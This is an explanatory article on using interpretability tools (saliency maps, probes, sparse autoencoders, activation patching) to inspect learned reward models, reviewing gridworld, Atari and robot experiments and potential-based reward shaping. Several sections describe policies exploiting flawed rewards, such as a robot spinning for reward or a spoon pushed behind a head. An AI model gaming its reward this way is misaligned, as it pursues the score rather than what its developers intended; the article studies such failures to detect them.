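# Inspecting the internals of learned reward models with interpretability tools

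## What a reward model is and how its internals can be examined

A reward model is a neural network that takes in some behaviour, such as a move in a game or an answer to a question, and outputs one number for how good that behaviour is. Developers then train a second system, called the policy, to obtain high numbers. This method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things out, receives rewards and shifts towards actions that brought higher rewards. For language models, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because the reward model learns its scores from human judgements. Whatever the number measures will shape the policy, so researchers have started to apply interpretability tools (methods for working out what goes on inside a network) to reward models as well as to the systems trained on them.

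### Where the reward comes from

Some tasks have a reward that is easy to specify, such as the score in an Atari game or the winner of a game of Go. Driving a car and answering a medical question do not, and attempts to write a reward function for such tasks tend to go wrong. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes two ways this happens. The function can omit something that users care about, or it can contain a quirk that a policy exploits to get high reward while behaving harmfully.

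Having a person rate everything the policy does would remove the need for a written rule, but reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to rate. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) instead fitted a reward network to people's comparisons of short segments of behaviour, while the policy trained on the reward the network currently predicted. In some domains people found comparing easier than giving a score, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

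Two kinds of reward model matter for what follows. The older kind scores the states of a game or simulated world, or the transitions between them: a state s, an action a and the state s′ that results. The input is often a screen image. (Comparisons are not the only way to train one. Michaud and colleagues fitted theirs directly to the true reward of the game.)

The newer kind is a converted language model. A language model of the usual design, a transformer, breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to that running vector, which is called the residual stream. At the end an output layer turns the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers take this output layer off and put a much smaller one in its place, as *Training language models to follow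 instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes. The replacement is the reward head:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the vector at the final token after the last layer, w is a learned vector of the same length, and b is a constant. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model with 32 layers, in which h has 4,096 entries. Whatever those layers compute about the prompt and the answer, h affects the score only through its component along w. To Nadaf, this suggests that reward models are in some respects easier to analyse than ordinary language models, since there is a single output number to explain instead of a distribution over some 50,000 tokens.

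The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the InstructGPT recipe in three steps. Developers first fine-tuned a language model on example answers, then trained a reward model on about 33,000 prompts with competing answers, and then optimised the language model against the reward model on another 31,000 prompts. Recent recipes have many more stages and, for some tasks such as mathematics, use programs to check whether an answer is right. Developers still use learned reward models for tasks that no program can check. DeepSeek's R1 recipe, for example, introduces them in its final stage for general preferences.

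### From comparisons to scores

A human comparison yields a winner and no number, so training needs a rule that links the two. Most reward models for language use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden positive strength p and sets the probability that item 1 beats item 2 at p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, turns this into

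P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If a reward model gives scores of 2.0 and 0.5 to two answers to the same prompt, the difference is 1.5, and the implied probability that a judge prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82.

Training works on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The loss for a pair is

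loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is about 0.20 if the judge chose the answer with the 2.0, and about 1.70 if the judge chose the other one. Two equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 either way. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, so the adjustment is about four and a half times as large when the judge chose the lower-scored answer (0.82 against 0.18). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

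The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82. Because both answers in a pair share a prompt, a reward model could add ten points to every answer about cooking and subtract ten from every answer about tax law without changing its loss. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not mean that the first answer is better. The constant b in the reward head also cancels, leaving a score difference of w·(h_chosen − h_rejected), which is what an explanation of a preference has to explain. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of value, and recommends judging reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs, their calibration and the behaviour they produce downstream.

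### What accuracy leaves open

Accuracy on held-out pairs is the share of unseen comparisons in which the reward model gives the chosen answer the higher score. It is a fair measure of how well the model predicts judgements like those it trained on. It is much weaker evidence of what the model is scoring, because the held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs and contain the same incidental patterns.

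Michaud and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that learns a reward for driving by watching people drive. Whenever the driver brakes, a dashboard indicator lights up, and the system comes to give positive reward to braking when the light is on. The light is a spurious feature, one that correlates with reward in the training data but is not what the reward is for. Recordings of ordinary driving will not expose the mistake, because the light and the braking always occur together. But pressing the brake pedal turns the light on, so a policy trained on this reward could collect it by braking on an empty motorway.

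They adapted the example from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), in which a network copies an expert's actions and no reward is involved. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains that a network that relies on the light does well as long as the light is visible but fails in a car where it is not, whereas a better network would respond to the pedestrian in the road. De Haan and colleagues found that giving the network more information made it perform worse in several benchmark control tasks and in realistic driving settings.

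A reward model can learn to rely on spurious features of text, such as length. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 70 per cent of the pairs they compared. A reward model that only counted words would get 70 per cent of the held-out pairs right, and that figure alone would not distinguish it from a mediocre judge of quality. Policy training makes the problem worse because it searches for whatever raises the score, and so produces answers unlike the ones people compared. To limit this, developers penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The penalty restricts how far the policy can exploit a spurious feature but does not remove the feature from the reward.

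Michaud and colleagues argue that when a trained policy behaves badly, its behavior alone doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or the training algorithm failed to find a good policy for a correct reward. Developers can distinguish the two by examining the reward model directly, which they can do before any policy exists.

Michaud and colleagues also argue that an objective may be simpler to understand than the policy pursuing it. They use an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a local friend drives a visitor to the airport in a strange city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict where the car will end up, because the friend's goal is much simpler to describe than the route. Michaud and colleagues grant that human objectives as a whole are too complicated to write down, but they expect that complexity to stay roughly constant while policies become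 more complex as they become more capable. The advantage of examining rewards would therefore increase over time.

This is an expectation rather than a measured result, and it applies less well to language models than it first appears to. The objective may be simple, but researchers examine a network that approximates it, and in RLHF that network is a converted language model with billions of parameters. The argument about ambiguous failures holds up better because it does not depend on simplicity.

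### Tools that observe and tools that intervene

Some tools record what a network does on an input without changing its computation, while others change something and measure the effect on the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as the difference between correlational and causal evidence. Observation can show that the network represents the brake light somewhere, but an intervention is needed to show that the score depends on it.

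Gradient saliency is an observing tool that computes the derivative of the score with respect to each input value, such as each pixel, and displays the sizes of these derivatives as a picture called a saliency map. Bright pixels are those where a tiny change would affect the score. In the car example, it would be reassuring if the map highlighted the road and worrying if it highlighted the dashboard. The derivative describes only small changes around one input. Barez and colleagues also report that different methods in this family can give quite different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters.

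Occlusion saliency blurs one region of the image at a time, records how much the score changes, and draws the results as a heat map. The blur removes information about the exact position of objects and, if the input is a series of frames, about their motion. Michaud and colleagues prefer this method for large images, where a block of pixels usually matters more than any single pixel. Because the method intervenes only on the input, it shows which regions influence the score but not how the network uses them.

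Counterfactual inputs are inputs that a researcher edits or builds by hand to test a specific guess. Like occlusion, this method intervenes on the input. For the car, a counterfactual might be an image with a pedestrian in the road and tape over the indicator light, or one with the light on and nobody ahead. For a language model, it might be an answer next to the same answer padded with empty sentences. Michaud and colleagues use saliency maps to form guesses and counterfactuals to test them. Testing takes longer but can show whether a guess is right. Using saliency maps and altered games, they found that an Atari reward model relied on the score displayed on the screen.

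A linear probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property, say whether an answer flatters the user, from the vectors inside the network (its activations). The probe only observes. If it succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but later layers may never use it. It may also have found something that merely goes along with the property, which brings the brake light back one level up. A common check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better the real one does. Researchers can turn a probe into an intervention by null-space projection, which deletes from an activation the part that lies along the probe's direction v:

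h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

If deleting a part changes the network's output, that part mattered. An unchanged output is inconclusive, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere in another form.

Probes need a property chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. Its encoder turns h into a list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and its decoder D rebuilds h from them. In the standard form, training minimises the average of

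‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Training usually holds the decoder's directions at length one, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking its coefficients and lengthening its directions to match. Another version drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients. For activations with 4,096 entries, an SAE eight times as wide learns 32,768 directions, called SAE features. Researchers usually label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the labels are interpretations. Barez and colleagues report that in badly tuned SAEs, between 10 and 50 per cent of the features may never or almost never activate. Decomposing an activation this way is observation, and it becomes an intervention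 only when someone changes a coefficient and feeds the result back into the network.

Ablation removes a feature or component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measures how the output changes. The choice of value can matter, because zeroing a component whose output is always large gives the rest of the model unusual input. As with null-space projection, finding no effect is weak evidence that the removed part is unimportant, since other components may perform the same function.

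Attribution estimates how much each component or feature contributes without removing anything. One common method takes the difference in a component's activation between two inputs and multiplies it by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once, whereas testing components directly takes a separate run for each. The method is a linear approximation of a nonlinear network, and it can miss effects that arise only when several components change together. Reward heads also allow the score to be split exactly into one term per component, but this too only observes the model without changing it.

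Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and measures the change in output. Nadaf points out that reward models suit it unusually well, because a preference pair already supplies the two inputs. In the earlier example, the chosen answer scored 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5. Suppose a researcher runs the model on the rejected answer, replaces one layer's output with its output on the chosen answer, and the score rises to 1.4. This recovers 0.9 of the 1.5 points between the answers, or 60 per cent, which suggests that the layer's output is enough to produce much of the preference. Patching in the other direction, from the rejected answer into the chosen one, tests whether the preference depends on that output. The fractions for different components need not add up to one, and a single fraction can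 exceed one or fall below zero. A patch can also leave the network in a state that no real text would produce, and the score may then change because the patch has triggered an unrelated part of the computation. Nadaf's software checks for this by measuring how far each patched activation lies from those that ordinary preference data produce.

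## Saliency maps of gridworld and Atari reward models

Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had yet applied interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions. The closest work they knew of, by Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos, fitted decision trees to a reward function and explained the trees, so it could miss any fault that the trees did not reproduce. Michaud and colleagues were not quite right, because *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) had already included heat maps of eight Atari reward models in an appendix. Those maps only illustrated a new training method and led to no experiments, whereas Michaud and colleagues tested what they inferred from theirs.

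They simplified the learning problem by training a network to predict the true reward of each transition that an expert policy produced while playing the game. The network did not have to learn from annotators' mistakes or infer rewards from comparisons, so they expected this to give more faithful reward models than human data would. If a model still learned the wrong rule, neither of those problems could explain it. The one remaining weakness was that an expert's transitions cover only part of what can happen in a game.

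### A gridworld model that responds to missing goals

In CoinFlipGoal, the simplest game, an agent moves around a grid rendered as an 11 × 11 greyscale image. At the start of each episode, the game places one goal block at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and covers it, and 0 otherwise. The reward model takes two images, s from before the move and s′ from after it, and outputs R(s, s′).

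The game's rule uses both images to check whether the agent in s′ covers a goal that was visible in s. Once the agent is standing on the goal, s′ no longer shows where the goal was, so a network that had learned this rule should respond to s.

Michaud and colleagues made gradient saliency maps of the 242 pixels in the two images. In the six transitions they show, the gradients were much larger in s′ than in s. This surprised them, and they guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in s′ and 1 otherwise.

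The rule works because CoinFlipGoal has exactly one goal, which disappears from the image only when the agent stands on it. Apart from moves that begin with the agent already on the goal, the two rules give the same reward on every transition the game can produce. Testing on held-out transitions from the same game could not have distinguished them, and neither could more training data.

To separate the rules, Michaud and colleagues built three transitions by hand that CoinFlipGoal never produces:

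| Hand-made transition | True reward | Guessed rule | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | 0 | A large negative number |

The model's output differed from the true reward all three times. The first two outputs closely match the guessed rule. The third fits less well because it is negative, and the rule as stated never goes below 0. Michaud and colleagues accordingly describe the network as giving negative reward when goals are present. The model seems to work more like a sum that starts near 1 and decreases when goals are visible than like an if-then rule.

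The gradients were not enough by themselves because a map of gradient sizes discards the sign, so a bright pixel at the goal would look the same whether the model rewarded or penalised the goal. The hand-made transitions revealed the sign. They are weaker evidence that the model ignores s, because Michaud and colleagues describe them as adding or removing goals in the environment as a whole. That part of the guess still rests on the gradients. A transition that changed s but not s′ would have tested it directly.

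### A wrong rule that still trained a good policy

Michaud and colleagues then built a second game, TwoGoals, which has the same true reward but a goal in both corners at once. In this game, the model trained on CoinFlipGoal gave about 0 instead of 1 when the agent reached a goal, and slightly negative values instead of 0 when the agent was anywhere else.

Despite the flaws in the learned reward, policies trained on it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) earned almost the same return, meaning total true reward per episode, as policies trained on the true reward in both games. The learned reward still scored reaching a goal higher than not reaching one, which was enough for the policies to do well. Some families of changes to a reward, including potential shaping, leave the best behaviour unchanged, and EPIC, a measure of the distance between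 reward functions, ignores such changes. The uncertainty bands on the training curves reflect only the limited number of test episodes, not how much the result would vary if someone trained the reward model again.

The saliency map and the hand-made transitions revealed a real fault, but it did no harm in TwoGoals. Michaud and colleagues describe a game in which it would do harm, where the grid contains an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. Under the learned reward, an agent should head for that object because a grid with no goals scores close to 1, even though the agent's true return would be 0.

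They did not build this game, but a measurement supports the prediction, because the first hand-made transition gave the score for a grid with no goals. The learned reward might even make destroying the goals the better choice when the agent can still reach one. In a game with two goals, reaching one scores about 0, and removing both scores about 1. If the episode then continued on the empty grid, the agent might collect that reward again at every step.

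Returns alone would not have revealed this reward model's fault in either game. The fault appears only in an environment with a way to make goals disappear, and a developer who had not inspected the reward model would have no particular reason to test it in one.

### The ball in Breakout and the score in Seaquest

Atari games are a harder test because the images are larger and the events that earn reward are more varied. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into rows of bricks, and in Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies. Michaud and colleagues shrank each frame to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels and stacked the latest four frames so that the model could detect movement. Their Atari reward models take only s′, the four-frame stack, and predict 1 if the move scored a point and 0 otherwise.

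A ball or a digit is larger than one pixel, so they switched from gradients to occlusion saliency, which Samuel Greydanus and colleagues had introduced for Atari policies. If x_ij is the input after a Gaussian filter (one that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours) has blurred the region around position (i, j), the map's value there is

saliency(i, j) = |R(x) − R(x_ij)|

For example, a reward model might output 0.95 for a frame in which the ball is about to break a brick. If blurring the ball lowers the output to 0.30, the map gets a value of 0.65 at that position. If blurring an empty corner lowers the output only to 0.94, the corner gets 0.01 and stays dark. Michaud and colleagues also tried four other ways of assigning importance to inputs (integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLift and Shapley values) and found that they worked poorly on their reward models.

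In Breakout, the ball was usually the brightest region of the saliency map. This is desirable because a ball far from the bricks cannot be scoring, while one close to the bricks and moving towards them probably is. In Seaquest, the score display was most consistently the brightest region.

Breakout also displays a score, but the timing of score updates explains the difference between the two models. When the ball breaks a brick, Breakout gives the reward immediately but updates the displayed number one step later. The image the model receives still shows the old score, which doesn't help it predict this reward. Seaquest updates the number in the same step. With four frames in the stack, the model can detect whether the score pixels have just changed and, if they have, predict a reward of 1. It doesn't need to read the digits or represent submarines and enemies.

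The same procedure produced both models, but the delay in Breakout's display happened to rule out the easier solution, so the Breakout model relied on the ball instead.

Michaud and colleagues had trained both models with the score visible, so they checked this by removing the score from the observations. The Breakout model's output did not change, and it still gave 0 and 1 at the right times. The Seaquest model's output became much noisier. They recommend removing the score before testing reward learning on Atari games, since otherwise the model may not have to learn anything about the game.

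*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* had already blacked out the score area in all seven of its Atari games. Brown and colleagues had also masked the score and the number of lives so that the network would not learn to look only at the score, for instance by counting its digits. In Seaquest they also masked the oxygen meter and the number of rescued divers. The occlusion map adds evidence that a network trained with the score on screen comes to rely on it, at least in a game where the display updates in time.

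### How well the learned rewards trained policies

Michaud and colleagues also trained policies for 10 million steps on each reward, with the score displayed and with it removed. The reward models were the same ones as before, trained with the score on screen. The returns are in true game reward, and the last column gives the learned reward's result as a share of the true reward's:

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Share |
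|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

They describe the performance of the policy trained on the noisy Seaquest reward as "somewhat comparable" to that of one trained with the score present. This is fair if they are comparing the two learned-reward policies, since the first policy's 540 is 76 per cent of the second's 712. But few people would call 540 comparable to the result of the policy trained on the true reward with the score present, since it is only 31 per cent of that result.

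The figure in the last row rises to 58 per cent mostly because its denominator, the true-reward policy's return, fell. Removing the score cut that return by 47 per cent and the learned-reward policy's by 24 per cent. The drop for the true-reward policy is odd, because the true reward does not depend on what is on the screen. Perhaps the score was also hidden from the policies, which had been using it in some way, or perhaps the runs just differ by chance. Breakout raises the same problem. Removing the score there did not affect the reward model's output, yet the learned-reward policy's return still fell by 37 per cent, against 28 per cent for the true-reward policy.

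The table has no error bars and does not give the number of training runs behind each figure. Returns in reinforcement learning can vary a good deal from run to run, so these differences don't support strong conclusions. Michaud and colleagues also describe the Seaquest policy as better than random without listing a random policy's return. The table shows little more than that a policy trained with a reward model missing its main input still scored several hundred points.

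I would put more weight on the rows with the score displayed, because there the reward models had the inputs they were trained on. Even in those rows, policies trained on the reward models reached only about 40 per cent of the result achieved with the true reward. The Breakout model gave the right output at the right times on the recorded play, but training a policy on it worked much less well than training on the true reward.

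Policies reach situations that the expert never produced, and the reward model may score those situations incorrectly, but nobody has checked whether this explains the gap.

Results from other teams suggest that how the reward model is trained matters a lot. Brown and colleagues learned reward models from rankings of 12 mediocre games, with the score masked, and their policies scored 221.3 in Breakout and 747.3 in Seaquest. These are the best of three runs with a different training budget, so the comparison is rough. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used computer-generated comparisons and reported a score of about 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

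### Whether a saliency map explains anything

Researchers often interpret saliency maps without testing their interpretations. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers had used such maps to explain game-playing policies, and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence, and in one of those cases the evidence was saliency maps from additional runs. Some claims were impossible to refute, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

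Atrey and colleagues object that blurring or masking pixels produces images the game would never render, so a network's output on them may not mean much. A change in pixels also doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in anything a person would name, such as a tunnel or an enemy. They propose changing the state of the game and having the game render the new image, which they did with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games with adjustable settings.

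In one test, Atrey and colleagues examined the well-known claim that agents trained on Breakout learn to aim at tunnels. These agents often break a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball through it, and saliency maps can be bright around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways. If the claim were true, the bright region should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right, so the brightness depended on where the tunnel was. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.

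Another test, closer to the Seaquest result, used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, and fell most when the numbers followed no order, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one were statistically insignificant. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it.

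They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring and forming hypotheses but should not count as explanations. Michaud and colleagues take much the same view of their own maps. The objection is somewhat weaker for reward models than for policies, because a claim about a reward model only has to predict one number for one input, while a claim that an agent aims at tunnels is about a long series of actions.

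The gridworld experiment meets Atrey and colleagues' standard well. Michaud and colleagues stated a definite rule and tested it by changing objects in the game rather than blurring pixels, and the outputs could have refuted it. The sample is small, with three transitions and one reward model, but the outputs were far from the true rewards.

The Atari experiments meet this standard only in part. Removing the score showed that the Seaquest model clearly depends on the display. Part of the resulting noise could be a reaction to the unfamiliar blank area, though the Breakout model coped with the same change. A cleaner test would change the displayed number when nothing has happened and check whether the model predicts a reward. The timing explanation is convincing but rests on reasoning about the two games. Delaying the Seaquest display by one frame and retraining would test it. The account of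 how the Breakout model uses the ball is the least secure, since nobody moved the ball.

The earlier maps by Brown and colleagues show that a sensible-looking map guarantees little, because a reward model can respond to the right objects and still reward the wrong thing about them. They made the maps by covering each 3 × 3 square with the game's background colour and measuring the change in predicted reward. In Pong, the map was brightest at the ball, with some weight on the paddles, which seems right, but the reward model gave higher reward to long games with no clear winner. In Hero, a maze game, the model responded to the player's character, the walls and an explosion, but the policy trained on it scored 0. Brown and colleagues took their maps to suggest that the networks were learning relevant features, which may well be true.

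Brown and colleagues' Breakout map also put most of its weight on the remaining bricks and less on the ball, unlike the map that Michaud and colleagues found. The difference probably comes from how the models were trained. Brown and colleagues' model had to tell better games from worse ones, and the number of bricks left is a good measure of progress. Michaud and colleagues' model had to predict whether a given move scores, which depends on where the ball is. Two models of the same game can therefore produce quite different maps without either being faulty.

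### Reward models trained on preferences

The Atari and gridworld models of Michaud and colleagues learned from true rewards, which leaves open whether the method is useful for models that learn from comparisons. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) applied gradient saliency to such models in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their tasks were simulated robot problems, and the inputs were measurements such as joint angles and distances instead of images. They computed the preferences from a known true reward so that they could check the results against it.

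With 52,326 preference pairs for training, the reward models were very accurate on unseen pairs, and the policies trained on them mostly failed:

| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: move an arm's tip to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding: bring food to a person's mouth | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching: scratch a spot on an arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

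Tien and colleagues could also tell that the learned reward, not policy training, was at fault in Reacher. The reward model gave the failing policy 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, so training had found a policy that the model scored highly. In HalfCheetah, a running-robot task, the reward model trained on the largest dataset correctly scored the good policy far above the poor one, which pointed to a failure of policy training.

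For the saliency maps, they followed Michaud and colleagues' gradient method, but also computed the gradient at every time step of an episode and plotted how much each input varied over the episode. The plots of variation mattered in Reacher, where the trained robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The gradient for the arm's angular velocity was positive but small, so it would not have stood out on a map of gradients alone. But velocity can vary widely, and a gradient of 0.1 on an input that changes by 50 adds as much to the reward as a gradient of 5 on an input that changes by 1. The robot therefore got a large reward by spinning, even though the correlation in the training data was weak.

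In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon towards the person's mouth and then past it, behind the head. In most training episodes, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the model had learned to reward a lower signed distance instead of a lower absolute distance. The signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The saliency map showed a nearly constant gradient for this input, whereas the gradient of a correct reward would change sign when the spoon passes the mouth.

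Tien and colleagues then tested the effect of irrelevant inputs by removing them and retraining. In Reacher, the policy improved as they removed more of these inputs. In Feeding, removal did not help, because the distance between spoon and mouth matters and the model had only learned the wrong relationship between that distance and reward. A search for inputs that should be irrelevant would have missed this fault.

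These maps are limited as an advance check. Tien and colleagues computed them on episodes from a policy that had already failed. The Feeding model's gradient points the right way when the spoon is in front of the face, so a map of ordinary training episodes would probably have looked fine. To find the fault before training a policy, someone would have had to think of putting the spoon behind the head, which takes the same kind of imagination as the goal-destroying object did. Validation accuracy would not have given a warning either. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5 per cent.

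*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) takes a different approach to learned rewards in simulated worlds. It pairs a stretch of behaviour with an alternative and shows the average reward that the model gives to each. The alternatives are behaviour that the environment allows, so they avoid the impossible images that Atrey and colleagues objected to. They can also show what the model rewards across several steps. However, the user sees only the contrasts that the method generates, with one alternative for each original.

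Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six gridworld tasks that deliberately include spurious features. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, the water settles at the goal. A reward model may therefore learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by standing still anywhere.

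This happened in some training runs but not in others on the same task. In a version with lava on the grid, policies from standard preference learning had an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how often the reward model picked up the spurious feature. This is a problem for saliency studies, which tend to examine very few networks. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers typically make maps for a single trained agent on a few inputs and then interpret them by eye. A reward model that passes such an inspection may come from a run that happened to avoid the spurious feature, so a developer who retrains it would need to inspect it again.

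## Reward functions that look different but train the same behaviour

After a change to the game, the gridworld and Seaquest reward models gave very different outputs but still trained usable policies. Michaud and colleagues explain that the size of a change in reward is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 does not change which policy is best, whereas swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may hardly change the numbers but can change the policy substantially. Saliency maps do not distinguish harmless changes in output from harmful ones, so they highlight both.

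Subtracting one reward function from another does not reliably show whether they train the same behaviour. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two reward functions can be far apart numerically and still rank all policies in the same order, as R and 1,000R do, or be almost identical and rank them in opposite orders, as 0.001R and −0.001R do.

### Potential shaping

Rescaling is easy to recognise, but potential shaping is not. It uses a function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to every state, and it changes the reward for each transition as follows:

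R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any choice of potentials.

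Suppose an agent moves along a chain of states from A to B to C, and R gives 1 for reaching C and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 0.9, Φ(B) be 5, and the other potentials be 0.

| Move | R | Added term | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |

The discounted return from A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under R and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under R′, even though R′ appears to reward reaching B and penalise going on to C. The returns would also match if the agent could wait at B forever. Each step of waiting would earn 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 under R′, and after discounting these losses would add up to exactly 4.5, cancelling the reward for reaching B and leaving a return of 0, the same as under R.

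The same cancellation happens in longer episodes, because the agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure. After T steps, the added terms sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero as T grows (in episodes that end, the final state must have a potential of zero). The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the policies' ranking does not change.

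*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, shows how a bonus that doesn't correspond to a potential can change the best behaviour. A bicycle loses 1 point per move on the way to a goal worth 100, and a designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. The bicycle now gains 2 points for a move forward and loses 1 for a move back, so it gains a point on every round trip and scores highest by going back and forth forever without reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every move back, the bonus corresponds to a potential that rises by 3 per step, and the bicycle loses 2 points on a round trip, as it did originally. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with the same fault, in which the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

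Ng and colleagues also proved that any kind of change other than shaping and positive rescaling can make the resulting policy suboptimal, unless one assumes more about the environment. One could assume, for example, that the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed. Then, if an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 1 in each room is worth the same on average as 2 in one and nothing in the other. Skalse and colleagues state that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive rescaling and this kind of redistribution. More changes are harmless if only the best policies need to be preserved, not the whole ranking, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set.

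### Searching for a reward that is easier to read

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use potential shaping to simplify a learned reward before anyone inspects it. They note that human feedback may already be shaped, because people reward incremental progress.

Their method searches the reward functions that shaping can produce from the learned one and picks the one with the lowest score on a proxy for how hard it is to read. A table or a small neural network represents Φ, and gradient descent adjusts it to lower that score. The reward model stays fixed, and it can be of any kind because the method needs only its outputs.

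Jenner and Gleave tried two types of cost function, sparsity and smoothness. The sparsity cost averages |r|, or log(1 + |r|), over many transitions, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The smoothness cost does the same with the difference between consecutive rewards, which favours rewards that change gradually. They recommend showing users the result for each cost, since a reward can be easy to read for different reasons.

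In the chain, the absolute rewards add up to 8.5 under R′ and 1 under R, so R has the lower sparsity penalty. But setting Φ(B) to 1 would reduce the total to 0.9, all of it for reaching B. The search therefore may not return the reward a designer would have written, although any reward it finds is equivalent.

The first tests used 10 × 10 gridworlds with known rewards. One reward gave 1 at a single goal square, and another favoured a diagonal path to the goal. Jenner and Gleave disguised both with shaping based on the distance to the goal, on the negative of that distance and on random potentials. Preprocessing recovered something close to the original each time.

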